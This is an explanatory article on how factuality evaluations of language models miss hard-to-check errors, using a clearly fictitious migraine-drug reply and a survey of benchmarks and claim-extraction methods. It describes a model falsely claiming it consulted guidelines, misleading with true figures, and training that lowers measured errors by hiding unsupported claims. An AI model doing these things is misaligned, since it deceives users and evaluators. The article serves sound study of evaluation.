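# Checkable and Uncheckable Errors in the Evaluation of AI Factuality

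## Which errors can be checked, and which cannot

In research on language models (the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), factuality means how far a model's written statements are true. Developers and outside researchers measure it by asking a model a set of questions, comparing its answers with reference answers or web documents, and reporting what share is supported. Some also use such scores to train models.

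A factuality test counts only the errors its grader can recognise. A grader can quickly find out that a cited paper does not exist, but takes longer to find out that a real paper does not support the sentence citing it. A false explanation of why a treatment works may pass every check the grader can practically make. So when a model's measured error rate falls, the model may have become more truthful, or its remaining errors may be ones the test cannot detect.

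Suppose a model's answers contain 100 claims, meaning statements that are either true or false. Twenty are false, and the grader catches 12 of them. The developer trains a new version, and the grader catches only 4 false claims in another 100. If the grader still misses 8, the number of false claims has fallen from 20 to 12. If it now misses 16, there are still 20. The published error rate is 4 percent in both cases because it leaves out the hidden rate, the share of all claims that are false but that the evaluation misses. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, describe factuality scores as proxies for this reason among others, and warn that "higher automatic scores need not imply more truthful answers".

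### An answer with eight faults

Imagine that a person of 70 asks a chatbot whether cavrelin, a drug for preventing migraine, is worth trying. The drug is fictitious, and so are the papers and all the facts about them, which makes it possible to say exactly what is wrong with each sentence of the reply:

> Cavrelin is worth trying. (1) Hartmann and Osei's 2021 trial in *Annals of Migraine Care* found that it halves the number of days with migraine. (2) Lindqvist (2019) showed that it is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets. (3) The usual starting dose is 50 mg a day. (4) Emergency visits for migraine have fallen since the drug was launched, because more people are taking it. (5) It prevents attacks in adults of every age. (6) In the largest trial, only 2 in 100 patients stopped taking it because of side effects. (7) Experts regard it as one of the better options. (8) I checked the current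 prescribing guidelines before answering.

A good model would seldom commit all eight faults in one paragraph. The faults differ greatly in how much work it takes to expose them. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how hard AI-written misinformation is to verify, has a five-level scale for that work. Level 1 takes less than a minute, level 2 requires a look at a few public sources, level 3 requires hours of research or specialist reading, and level 4 requires an expert or restricted data. Level 5 is for texts with several claims that need an expert, some of which may be impossible to settle. The scale was made for whole articles, so it is only a rough guide for single sentences.

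1. *A fabricated citation.* No such trial exists. A checker needs the journal's table of contents and a database of medical papers, which puts the work at level 1 or 2. Invented references have nonetheless turned up in published papers. The search settles only whether the trial exists: cavrelin might still halve the number of migraine days.

2. *A real paper cited for something it does not say.* Lindqvist's paper exists, but it compared two doses of cavrelin and excluded anyone on blood-pressure tablets. A checker has to get hold of the full text, perhaps from behind a paywall, and find the exclusion in the description of methods. That is level 3 for most people. The legal literature has a word for the equivalent fault, in which a real case appears in support of a ruling that the court never made: *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) uses the term "misgrounding".

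3. *A wrong number.* The official label gives 25 mg as the starting dose. Anyone who opens the label can see this in under a minute (level 1).

4. *An unsupported causal claim.* Emergency visits did fall, and public statistics show it. The trouble is the word "because". Visits might have fallen because other treatments improved or because clinics opened for longer. To test the claim, a checker needs records that link prescriptions to emergency visits, and someone able to analyse them. That is level 4, if such records exist at all.

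5. *An overgeneralization.* Every trial of cavrelin enrolled only people under 50. A checker has to collect the trials and compare their participants with the claim (level 3). Even then, the result is that the evidence stops at 50, which falls short of proof that the drug fails in a person of 70.

6. *A misleading omission.* The figure of 2 in 100 is correct. But the trial opened with a four-week trial run, and the investigators removed everyone who tolerated the drug badly before they began to count. Checking the figure takes a minute and yields the verdict "true". Finding the fault takes the full trial report, enough training to know why the early removals matter, and a judgment about what a patient will conclude from the sentence. That is level 3 or 4.

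7. *A vague appeal to experts.* Which experts, and better than what? A checker has to choose a reading before looking for anything. If the "experts" are the people who write national guidelines, an hour of reading may be enough. If they are neurologists in general, the claim calls for a survey that nobody has run. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decide less, communicate more*, met the same difficulty when they asked clinicians to check medical claims from the forum site Reddit. One poster had written that pineapple juice was good for sinus problems, without indicating whether the relief should come at once or gradually.

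8. *A false statement about what the model did.* The model consulted no guidelines. A log of the session would prove this in under a minute, but the log belongs to the company that runs the chatbot. Unless the chatbot displays its searches, an outsider is at level 4 (restricted data), and no amount of reading in a medical library will help.

### What makes an error checkable

A checker can look up two things the reply names, the Hartmann and Osei trial and the Lindqvist paper. Both are checkable artifacts, a term that covers citations, links, quotations, case numbers and anything else in an answer whose existence or wording a person can look up. Looking them up shows that the trial was invented and that the Lindqvist paper exists, but the sentence about the Lindqvist paper is probably more dangerous for a patient with high blood pressure.

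A checkable error is a falsehood that the evaluation in use can identify with the evidence and effort it has. An uncheckable error is one it cannot identify, though an evaluation with more evidence or effort might. The wrong dose is checkable because a grader can compare it with the label, but it is not an artifact. Both definitions depend on the evaluation, since the same sentence can be checkable for one grader and uncheckable for another.

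Whether an error can be checked depends most obviously on the checker's budget. An automatic grader that reads ten search results per claim will probably catch the dose and may well catch the invented trial. With an afternoon and the full trial reports, it could also detect that no participant was over 50. Access matters too, whatever the budget. A journal subscription, hospital records or the chatbot's own logs can make a hopeless check quick. Two people with the same trial report may still reach different verdicts if only one of them knows how a trial run affects the count of side effects. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) gives a similar list of reasons why subtle errors get past the people and systems meant to stop them: limited budgets, volume, ambiguity and dependence on context.

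Checkability is therefore a matter of degree, which affects how to interpret a falling error rate. Suppose the developer trains the chatbot until the grader with ten search results finds no errors. The new reply gives the right dose, but instead of citing Hartmann and Osei, it states that "research shows" cavrelin halves the number of migraine days. The measured errors have fallen from two to zero, but only the dose has really been corrected. Removing the false reference is a partial improvement, but it also removes the names that let a checker discover that the claim had no support.

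### Three meanings of "unverifiable"

Researchers often set claims aside as "unverifiable", and the word runs together three situations that call for different treatment.

Some content, such as the advice "Cavrelin is worth trying," is neither true nor false. The guidelines for annotators in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) exclude sentences of the form "You should do X", along with speculation and interpretation, because no evidence could objectively settle them. Matters of taste also belong in this category, such as "Vanilla is the best flavor," an example from *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025). So does fiction, since a short story about a miracle drug is not a claim about medicine. An evaluation can skip such content without loss, as long as it still checks the facts behind any advice.

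Other statements are true, but nobody can find the evidence. A patient's attacks may really have begun in the week after a house move that no document records. Medicine has many questions on which evidence is missing whichever way the truth lies. Joseph and colleagues describe a Reddit post suggesting that grapefruit may change how two epilepsy drugs work. No randomised trial (an experiment that assigns patients to treatments by chance) has tested this for one of the drugs, oxcarbazepine, in people with epilepsy, and such a trial may not be feasible. The poster could be right. Joseph and colleagues list four reasons why trials cannot settle a medical claim:

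- the claim involves no treatment or other intervention that a trial could test;
- the trial would be unethical;
- the trial would be impractical;
- the answer would be of too little use for anyone to run the trial.

Their example of an unethical trial is one that would test the harm of smoking. It also shows that whether a claim counts as checkable depends on what evidence the checker accepts. A checker who accepted only randomised trials would have to call the harm of smoking unverifiable, even though decades of other research have established it.

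In the third situation, a claim is false but takes a lot of work to refute. "Because more people are taking it" and the sentence about blood-pressure tablets are both examples. These are the uncheckable errors, and they may go unnoticed when the error rate falls.

A test of wording alone cannot distinguish these last two situations. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) prompts a model to judge whether a claim is verifiable "without relying on external evidence", based on whether it is specific and objective. The statement that grapefruit weakens oxcarbazepine would pass this test, even though the checker would have no trial to read. Searching for evidence does not automatically separate the two situations either. Amatya and colleagues point out that VeriScore, a widely used scoring method, gives the same label to a false claim and to a true claim for which the search finds no support.

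### Hallucination and paltering

People usually call a language model's falsehoods hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines these as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Shao's definition is similar but adds that the errors can arise without anyone intending to deceive.

Other researchers define hallucination differently. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, reserve the word for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text that the user supplied. On their definition, a model that repeats a popular falsehood from its training data is wrong but not hallucinating. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the field, counts even a correct statement as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it. These definitions are useful for studying why a model went wrong, but OpenAI's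 is better for judging whether a model has become more truthful, because it depends on whether the statement is false. It covers both checkable and uncheckable errors, so the invented trial and the false claim about blood-pressure tablets are both hallucinations.

It does not cover the sentence about side effects, which contains no false statement. Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Paltering*, give the example of a tournament bridge player who, when asked about past successes, mentions reaching the finals of a world championship. The player leaves out that a tenth of the pairs reach the finals and that the player's other results were usually worse. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2014), in *Artful Paltering*, distinguish paltering from lying, which requires a false statement, and from omission, in which the speaker fails to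 disclose something. A reply that never mentioned side effects would be an omission. The cavrelin reply is paltering because it gives a true figure that leads the patient to a false conclusion.

Both works treat paltering as deliberate. A grader who has only the text of an answer cannot establish what a model intended, or whether "intended" is the right word. The part of the definition that applies to AI answers is the combination of true statements and a false impression, which is hard to detect. Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that even between people, a palter is harder to identify than a lie, partly because there is no plain falsehood to point to and partly because the speaker can claim that the listener misunderstood.

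### From question to score

An evaluation of long answers usually has five stages, and an error can drop out at any of them.

Whether an error can be checked depends first on the question. "What is the starting dose of cavrelin?" has one right answer, while "Is cavrelin worth trying?" does not. If every question in a test has a single right answer, the grader needs to do little more than compare each reply with the reference answer and record it as correct, wrong or, if the model declined to answer, an abstention.

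Longer replies need claim extraction, in which a second language model usually turns the answer into a list of separate claims. From the sentence about emergency visits, it might produce two claims, one for the fall and one for its cause, or it might keep only the first. SAFE, one of the methods that *ElementCheck* (2026) summarises, breaks the whole answer into individual facts, while VeriScore extracts only the claims that it classes as verifiable.

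The next step is to retrieve evidence. SAFE runs web searches for each fact. In Amatya and colleagues' set-up, VeriScore checked each claim against ten search results. A newer method, FaStFact, saves money by skipping the search for some claims when the model's confidence in the verdict is already high. It also uses longer passages from documents, because the short extracts on a results page often leave out important information.

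A grader, again usually a language model, then compares each claim with the search results and, in the simplest scheme, labels it "supported" or "not supported".

The last stage is to calculate a score, most commonly factual precision, which is the number of supported claims divided by the number of extracted claims. If the extraction step lists eight claims from the cavrelin reply and the grader finds support for four, factual precision is 4/8, or 50 percent. The four would probably include the figure of 2 in 100. A claim that the extraction step left out is not counted in either the four or the eight.

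## How benchmarks choose questions that can be graded

Designers include a question in a factuality benchmark only if they can specify in advance what counts as a correct answer. They could include a question about cavrelin's starting dose, but probably not "Why have emergency visits for migraine fallen?", so a model could answer the second question wrongly every time without losing points.

### One indisputable answer

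SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI released in late 2024, became the model for many later tests. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, set five rules for the annotators who wrote the questions:

- *The question has a single, indisputable answer.* "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both correct. The annotator had to ask "which city" or "which company".
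- *The answer does not change over time.* An annotator could ask about a character's partner in the TV series *Grey's Anatomy* only by naming a season.
- *Evidence supports the answer.* The annotator supplied a link, and a second annotator answered the question independently. The researchers kept it only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites.
- *The question is hard.* Four OpenAI models tried it, and at least one had to get it wrong.
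- *The answer was available by the end of 2023*, so that the test would be fair to all models trained on data up to that date.

About a third of the answers are dates, and a quarter are people's names. One question asks what day Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified Gold. Wikipedia is among the sources for about 3,500 of the questions.

Such questions would readily expose only one of the eight faults in the cavrelin reply, the wrong dose. The fall in emergency visits has no single agreed cause, and the answer to whether the drug works at 70 may change after the next trial, so neither suits a question with one fixed answer. A model that answers with one number cites no papers, so it cannot invent or misread any. A benchmark could ask what share of patients stopped because of side effects, but the reference answer would be the misleading figure of 2 in 100, and a model that repeated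 it would be marked correct.

A reply can also be marked correct when it contains false statements. The SimpleQA grader, a language model, marks a reply correct if it contains the reference answer and does not contradict that answer. A model that gives the right year for a treaty and then a false account of its causes still gets full marks.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they narrowed the problem. A long reply can contain dozens of claims, each of which may be hard to evaluate, so they used short questions to make measurement manageable. They also acknowledge that nobody knows whether a model that gets short answers right also gets long ones right. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) examines that question.

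SimpleQA's quality checks are the best argument for its narrow rules. Researchers who read 300 graded answers disagreed with the automatic grader about only two. A third annotator answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and 56 of those answers failed to match the reference. Some of the mismatches were mistakes by the grader or the annotator, but 28 came from faults in the questions. For example, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the naval reserve. If nearly 3 percent of questions about dates and names are still faulty after two people have agreed on the answers, a much higher share of questions about causes would presumably be faulty, and any developer with a low score could dispute it. This is a good reason to use SimpleQA to compare what models remember, but not to treat the score as a measure of truthfulness in general.

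### What the successors changed

Later designers mostly made the rules stricter. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the original set to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They also removed questions that were ambiguous or on which sources conflicted, and replaced some exact numbers with a range of acceptable answers.

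The researchers reported the F1 score of the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, after each step. F1 combines the percentage of all questions answered correctly with the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly, in an average that leans towards the lower of the two. The score was 54.0 before the researchers dealt with conflicting sources and 56.5 afterwards. It rose to 58.4 when they added ranges for numerical answers, then fell to 55.6 when they dropped questions that all the leading models could answer.

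Bang and colleagues say that PreciseWikiQA, the short-answer test in their HalluLens benchmark, has much in common with SimpleQA. The main difference is a result of how they define hallucination, which is by comparing a model's output with its training data.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, contains 6,000 questions on professional fields such as law, health and engineering. An automated system wrote them from authoritative sources. The questions are meant to be ones only an expert could answer, but the answers are still dates, names, numbers and places. For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is wrong. The system rejected a question about how much copper a mine would produce at a price of 70 cents a pound because it was ambiguous.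 The benchmark therefore does not test expert judgment, such as whether a trial's design supports its conclusion.

The larger change was in the scoring. Jackson and colleagues tell models to answer only when confident and subtract a point for each wrong answer, because counting only correct answers rewards guessing. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already published, added new ones, and rewrote existing questions that were ambiguous or had errors.

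*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's four-part FACTS suite, two parts of which closely resemble SimpleQA. FACTS Parametric tests a model's stored knowledge with 2,104 questions on subjects that users had shown interest in. It excludes yes-or-no questions, since a model can guess the answer, and each answer must appear in Wikipedia. Annotators rejected a question if they found sources both supporting and contradicting its answer, unless a simple correction would fix the question. FACTS Search lets models use a search engine. Each of its questions must have a single answer that is unlikely to change within five years.

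The other two parts accept longer replies. In FACTS Grounding, a model receives a document and a request, such as to summarize it, and must rely on that document alone. Graders can therefore check whether the model misread its source, which they can't do with SimpleQA. But the people writing the requests were told to avoid any that needed expert knowledge, logical reasoning or a judgment about what an author intended. Those exclusions would leave out much of the misreading that matters in medicine and law.

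FACTS Multimodal consists of questions about images. For each question, human annotators list the facts that a good reply must contain. A reply passes only if it covers those facts and does not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. One model's description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's black signature was white. SimpleQA's grader would not have penalized such an incidental mistake.

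Allowing longer answers makes grading less reliable. When Cheng and colleagues compared the automatic grader with human annotators, it detected 78 percent of the cases that contained a contradiction, but 37 percent of the cases it flagged contained none. These results are not directly comparable with the two disagreements in 300 for SimpleQA, but the difference is large enough to support the designers who prefer short answers.

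### Prompts for long answers

Some benchmarks ask for answers several paragraphs long. No reference answer could list every true statement a model might make, so the designers look for prompts on which a grader will find evidence for each claim. Three such benchmarks show how much the choice of prompts affects whether claims can be checked.

A language model wrote the roughly 2,000 prompts in LongFact from a list of topics. Many concern well-documented subjects. One asks for an overview of the International Monetary Fund, which a model with access to search results could answer by repeating the opening of the Wikipedia article. *FACTORY* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found prompts with no good answer, such as one about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed in 1494, before the United States existed.

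FactBench is built from requests that real users sent to chatbots, selected because they tended to provoke errors. This makes the test closer to ordinary use, but it also brings in untidy questions. One user asked which countries are strongest in the computer game *Civilization 5*. Another asked what might happen if the sales tax on public transport fell from 25 to 10 percent. Chen and colleagues searched FactBench's hard prompts for words such as "best" and "top" and concluded that 16 percent were asking for opinions. On such prompts a model can lose points because the grader finds no evidence either way, a result FactBench labels "undecidable".

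Chen and colleagues built FACTORY, a set of 10,156 prompts, to avoid both problems. Language models wrote prompts on subjects taken from Wikipedia titles. One automatic filter discarded prompts that seemed unanswerable, and another discarded those on which Meta's Llama models reached a factual precision of 60 percent or more. Thirty-nine annotators then reviewed the remaining prompts, spending about five minutes on each, and edited or rejected any that did not seek facts, needed further context, had no answer in trustworthy public sources, had an answer that would change over time, or invited an unsafe reply. Finally, the researchers selected a hard subset of 421 prompts.

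Six leading models of early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered prompts from LongFact, FactBench's hard prompts and FACTORY. All the models received passages from the same document collection and were told to include as many specific details as possible. Human annotators then checked the claims in 100 sentences per model for each set. Most models had a factual precision of over 90 percent on LongFact, compared with about 85 percent on FactBench's hard prompts, 75 percent on FACTORY as a whole and 60 percent on its hard subset. Changing only the prompts therefore raised the share of unsupported claims from about 10 percent to about 40 percent.

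Chen and colleagues' choice of prompts partly explains the 40 percent figure. They chose the hard subset because some of the Claude and GPT models under test had a precision of only about 50 percent on it. Also, "not factual" here means that annotators found no support online. FACTORY favours obscure subjects, and some true claims about them will have little or no support on the web.

Even so, models seem to make more errors on specific questions. Chen and colleagues also replaced 100 of the hard prompts with general questions about the same people and things. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this time without documents to consult, had higher precision on the general questions than on the original prompts. A likely reason is that a model can answer a general question with the facts it gets right most reliably, while a question about a football coach's first two seasons limits which facts it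 can use.

FACTORY's rules make grading fairer partly by excluding questions that people ask in practice. They exclude the sales tax question because it is hypothetical, but someone who wants to know whether a tax cut will fill more buses has to ask it. The question also invites the kind of confident causal claim that is hard to check. Long answers to permitted questions can still contain such claims, because the rules restrict only the questions. For example, one FACTORY prompt is about the "challenges" a coach encountered, and a reply could easily include a doubtful explanation of why the team lost.

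### The same models on different questions

Three models took the original AA-Omniscience and the FACTS suite in late 2025. The table shows the percentage that each got right.

| Model | AA-Omniscience | FACTS Parametric | FACTS Search | FACTS Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39 | 56 | 78 | 70 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 59 | 75 | 55 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 33 | 65 | 55 |

The first two columns both come from short questions that models answer from memory, but GPT-5 did much better on FACTS Parametric than on AA-Omniscience, while Claude 4.1 Opus did slightly worse. GPT-5's lead over Claude was 3 points on AA-Omniscience and more than 20 on FACTS Parametric, so the choice of test affects the gap between models as well as their scores. Some of the change in the gap must come from the models' willingness to guess, since Claude declined to answer 30 percent of the FACTS Parametric questions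 and GPT-5 declined 13 percent.

Another difficulty is that benchmarks use different denominators, as the current figures for AA-Omniscience show. Artificial Analysis defines its "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which includes partial answers and refusals. The figures below come from the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and its leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as they stood in autumn 2026. Entries marked "about" are derived from the net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

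| Model | Correct, out of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 70% | about 22% |

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. A model that knows more has fewer such questions, so Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 50 percent but gave a wrong answer to only about one question in six. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mistakenly defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. It gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54 percent and a hallucination rate of 88 percent, which would add up to 142 percent on that definition.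 With the correct denominator, the model answered about 40 percent of the questions wrongly.

Scores for long answers use another denominator, the number of extracted claims. If one of the 20 claims in a reply is false, its factual precision is 95 percent. Under the rules of FACTS Multimodal, the whole reply would fail if the false claim contradicted the list of facts, the image or common knowledge. Under SimpleQA's rules, the reply would count as correct as long as the false claim was not the one the question asked for. If one model has an error rate of 5 percent on one benchmark and another model has a rate of 17 percent on a different benchmark, readers therefore cannot tell from those rates which model is more truthful.

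Comparisons over time have similar problems. Artificial Analysis explains that most models score lower on version 1.1 because the easy questions were removed, not because the models became worse. Claude Fable 5.1's net score rose, however, from 43 on the earlier leaderboard to 46 on the new one.

These scores also can't be read as everyday error rates, because the questions were chosen to be difficult. GPT-4o answered 61 percent of SimpleQA's questions wrongly, but annotators had written those questions so that models like it would get them wrong. For FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five freely downloadable models had all failed. Choosing hard questions raises the measured error rate, while requiring gradable answers leaves out whole classes of error. There is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

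### Questions chosen by fact-checkers

Full Fact, a British charity that checks claims by politicians and the media, began publishing results from its AI benchmark in October 2026. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* explains that the charity asks leading models the same questions every day. Its staff judge the replies on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and "civic responsibility", which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy. The first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks and 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff annotated the replies by hand and compared them with benchmark answers.

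In a trial earlier that year, Full Fact had taken its questions from false claims circulating online, and it found 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models it tested, for instance, treated an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real. Questions chosen this way focus on falsehoods that people are likely to come across, but they do not measure how often models are wrong on other subjects.

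The newer benchmark catches some errors that the other tests exclude. SimpleQA excludes questions whose answers change over time, but Full Fact found chatbots presenting outdated policies and figures as current. It also found several models describing rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. The claim that cavrelin works in adults of every age has the same kind of fault. SimpleQA's rules would have required the question to name England or Scotland, so it would no longer test whether a model's answer recognises that the rules differ. Removing ambiguity from a question can therefore prevent a benchmark from detecting a mistake that would affect users.

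This breadth has drawbacks. Each of the 22 questions makes up more than 4 percent of the set, so the results cannot support a fine ranking of models. Two careful annotators may also disagree about whether a reply is balanced or which caveats it needs. The main factual weaknesses Full Fact reports are outdated information and missing national differences, which annotators can usually check against official documents. A false explanation of why asylum claims had risen would be harder to mark, though Full Fact's factuality criterion covers whether replies "correctly represent the evidence base", so annotators could object to such an explanation if they had the time and expertise to recognise that it was false.

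## How a long answer is split into claims, and what is left out

Most evaluations of long answers start with claim extraction, and the later steps use only the extracted claims. The extractor, usually a language model, follows written instructions (a prompt) and some worked examples. If the prompt or examples lead it to skip a false sentence, that sentence cannot lower the answer's score.

### FActScore and SAFE

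With *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for most later methods. They asked three systems (InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based Perplexity) for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT then drafted a list of the atomic facts in each biography, which the paper defines as short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Human annotators revised the lists, and other annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit because many were only partly right. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

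An answer's FActScore is the share of its atomic facts that Wikipedia supports. Every fact has the same weight, so a wrong birthplace lowers the score as much as an invented criminal conviction. The extractor keeps nearly everything in the text, which suits biographies because they consist mostly of names, dates and events, but it also keeps some opinions. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported facts and found that five were subjective statements, such as a journalist's tribute to the actor Chadwick Boseman that Perplexity had copied from Wikipedia.

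Annotators could also mark a fact as irrelevant, for example because it depended on an earlier fact that was false. They did not check these facts, but the published percentages show that they stayed in the denominator of the score. For Perplexity, 64.9 percent of the labels were "supported", 11.1 percent "not supported" and 14.8 percent "irrelevant", and the rest were for prompts it declined to answer. Its FActScore was 71.5 percent, but it would have been about 85 percent for the same biographies if the irrelevant facts had not counted.

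SAFE followed in 2024 and checked claims by searching the web, which created a problem that FActScore did not have. A grader with the right person's Wikipedia article open can check "His notable film credits include *The Game*", but the claim is useless as a search query because it doesn't name him. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes SAFE's solution as three steps. The extractor first lists the claims, using FActScore's prompt almost unchanged. A language model then replaces pronouns and other vague references with names. Finally, the model judges whether each claim is relevant enough to check and discards those that are not.

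The relevance check can discard claims that matter. Song and colleagues ran SAFE on five texts and found that it removed 11 percent of the 211 claims, and that 58 percent of the removed claims were relevant. In one case, someone asked what beautifully decorated castles looked like inside, and the answer gave Castello Maniace in Sicily as an example. SAFE dropped the claim about when the castle was built, and would presumably have dropped it even if the date had been wrong.

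### VeriScore keeps only what it can verify

Song and colleagues mainly objected that both methods extract content nobody could verify. For example, when an answer compared betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero's cape, SAFE listed the comparison as a claim. No website is likely to confirm it, so a grader would mark it unsupported and the model would lose points for an analogy that may have helped the reader. Song and colleagues consider this unfair because advice, examples and analogies are not factual errors. A model that explains things with analogies could also score worse than an equally accurate one that recites facts.

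VeriScore's extractor works through an answer one sentence at a time. It also sees the question, up to three preceding sentences and one following sentence, so that it can replace "he" or "the drug" with a name. It keeps claims that describe a single event, such as the founding of a company, or a single state, such as a town's location, along with any time or place needed to identify them. The prompt directs it to concentrate on names and numbers. It must skip:

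- stories and personal experiences;
- hypothetical statements;
- opinions and other subjective statements;
- suggestions, advice and instructions;
- lists of references.

If nothing verifiable remains in a sentence, the extractor returns "No verifiable claim." One example in the prompt is a sentence that quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett as saying that you can't get your youth back, and adds that NBA history might have been different if he had used his talents elsewhere. The correct output includes only the claim that Garnett said those words and leaves out the speculation about NBA history.

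On a literal reading of the prompt, VeriScore would extract most of the cavrelin reply, including the invented trial, the misread paper and the wrong dose. It would skip the recommendation that cavrelin is worth trying, which does no harm. But it might also skip the false sentence "I checked the current prescribing guidelines before answering" as a personal experience. It might or might not extract "Experts regard it as one of the better options". Under the rule about references, a bibliography of ten invented papers at the end of the reply would not have affected its score, although invented papers are among the easiest errors to check.

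Song and colleagues tested VeriScore's extractor on 120 texts, 15 from each of eight sources. For each text, three raters compared VeriScore's list of claims with SAFE's and chose the one with more verifiable and less unverifiable content. They preferred VeriScore's list in about 93 percent of their 360 judgments, and were hesitant about 19 of the 26 that favoured SAFE. The raters complained that SAFE's lists included trivial claims such as "3.2 is a number", and that SAFE had turned one statement about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims.

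This is good evidence that VeriScore's lists contain less clutter. However, the raters judged both methods by VeriScore's own aim. Song and colleagues also ran SAFE without its relevance check to save time and money, and that check might have removed some of the clutter. The test also did not measure which list better captured the falsehoods a reader would come away believing. These raters would probably have preferred a list that omitted a false but vague sentence, because vague sentences count as unverifiable.

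Song and colleagues also counted how many verifiable claims the extractor found per sentence in GPT-4's responses to different kinds of prompt.

| Kind of response | Verifiable claims per sentence |
|---|---|
| Creative stories | 0.03 |
| Everyday requests to ChatGPT | 0.92 |
| Explanations for laypeople | 1.71 |
| Answers to history questions | 1.90 |
| Biographies | 2.08 |
| Continuations of non-fiction books | 2.31 |

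The stories averaged 34 sentences, so the extractor found only about one claim in each, which suggests it can distinguish fiction from fact. The ratio for everyday requests is harder to interpret because those responses may consist largely of advice and instructions, which an evaluation can reasonably skip, or they may state facts in forms that the extractor misses.

### Later methods

Claimify, the method introduced in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, first selects the content worth checking, then works out what any unclear wording refers to (disambiguation), and then extracts the claims. Like VeriScore, it leaves out advice and interpretation.

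Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a small model called DAD to do a similar job in one pass. DAD receives the question, one sentence of the answer and the two sentences on either side. It then works through four steps:

1. It decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable, and skips the sentence if not.
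2. It rewrites the sentence so that it makes sense on its own. If the context is not enough to do this, it gives up on the sentence.
3. It notes relationships that the claims must preserve, such as cause, time, comparison and who said what.
4. It splits the sentence into minimal claims.

Because of step 2, a sentence can be left out for being ambiguous as well as for being subjective. The vague appeal to experts in the cavrelin reply might pass the first step but fail the second, because a reader can't tell from the reply who the experts are or which options they compared.

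*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a five-step extraction process that restores missing causes, times and comparisons, adds unstated context, and finally revises each claim to be concrete and objectively verifiable. This can make a vague claim checkable, but the extractor may also make the claim more specific than the answer was, so that the grader checks something the model never wrote.

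FaStFact extracts claims from chunks of text larger than a single sentence, and combines extraction with the confidence check that lets it skip some searches. It can therefore extract a false claim but not run a search to check it, if the model rates the claim as true with high confidence.

*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) describes a tool that checks and repairs the claims that other extractors produce. For each sentence, it tests whether every name, date, place and number appears in at least one of the claims drawn from it. If an extractor splits a sentence about Albert Einstein's theory and his Nobel Prize into two claims, and the second begins with "He", the tool puts Einstein's name back. The test is this strict because losing a single name or date can reverse the verdict on a claim.

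This protects the details that graders are already good at checking, but it does less for explanations. CREDENCE treats a clause beginning with "because" as a sign that a claim is too complex, and its repair rule splits the claim there. The rule could split the sentence about emergency visits into two true claims, that visits fell and that more people are taking cavrelin, and drop the false causal link between them. Tran and colleagues measure how well a list of claims preserves the meaning of the original sentence, but a poor result does not trigger a repair. They also mention DecMetrics (2025), which scores lists of claims for completeness and correctness, among other things.

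The methods also differ in how finely they divide a text. Magomere and colleagues ran FActScore's and VeriScore's prompts on single sentences from biographies written by ChatGPT, using the same small Llama model for both. FActScore's prompt produced about 11 claims per sentence, and VeriScore's produced fewer than 3. In a blind comparison of several methods, three of the researchers found that FActScore's lists were complete but highly repetitive, with trivial entries such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". FActScore's prompt is still in use. *Averaging Bias* (2026) reports using it with a larger model to split nearly 5,000 sentences from summaries into an average of 4.7 claims each.

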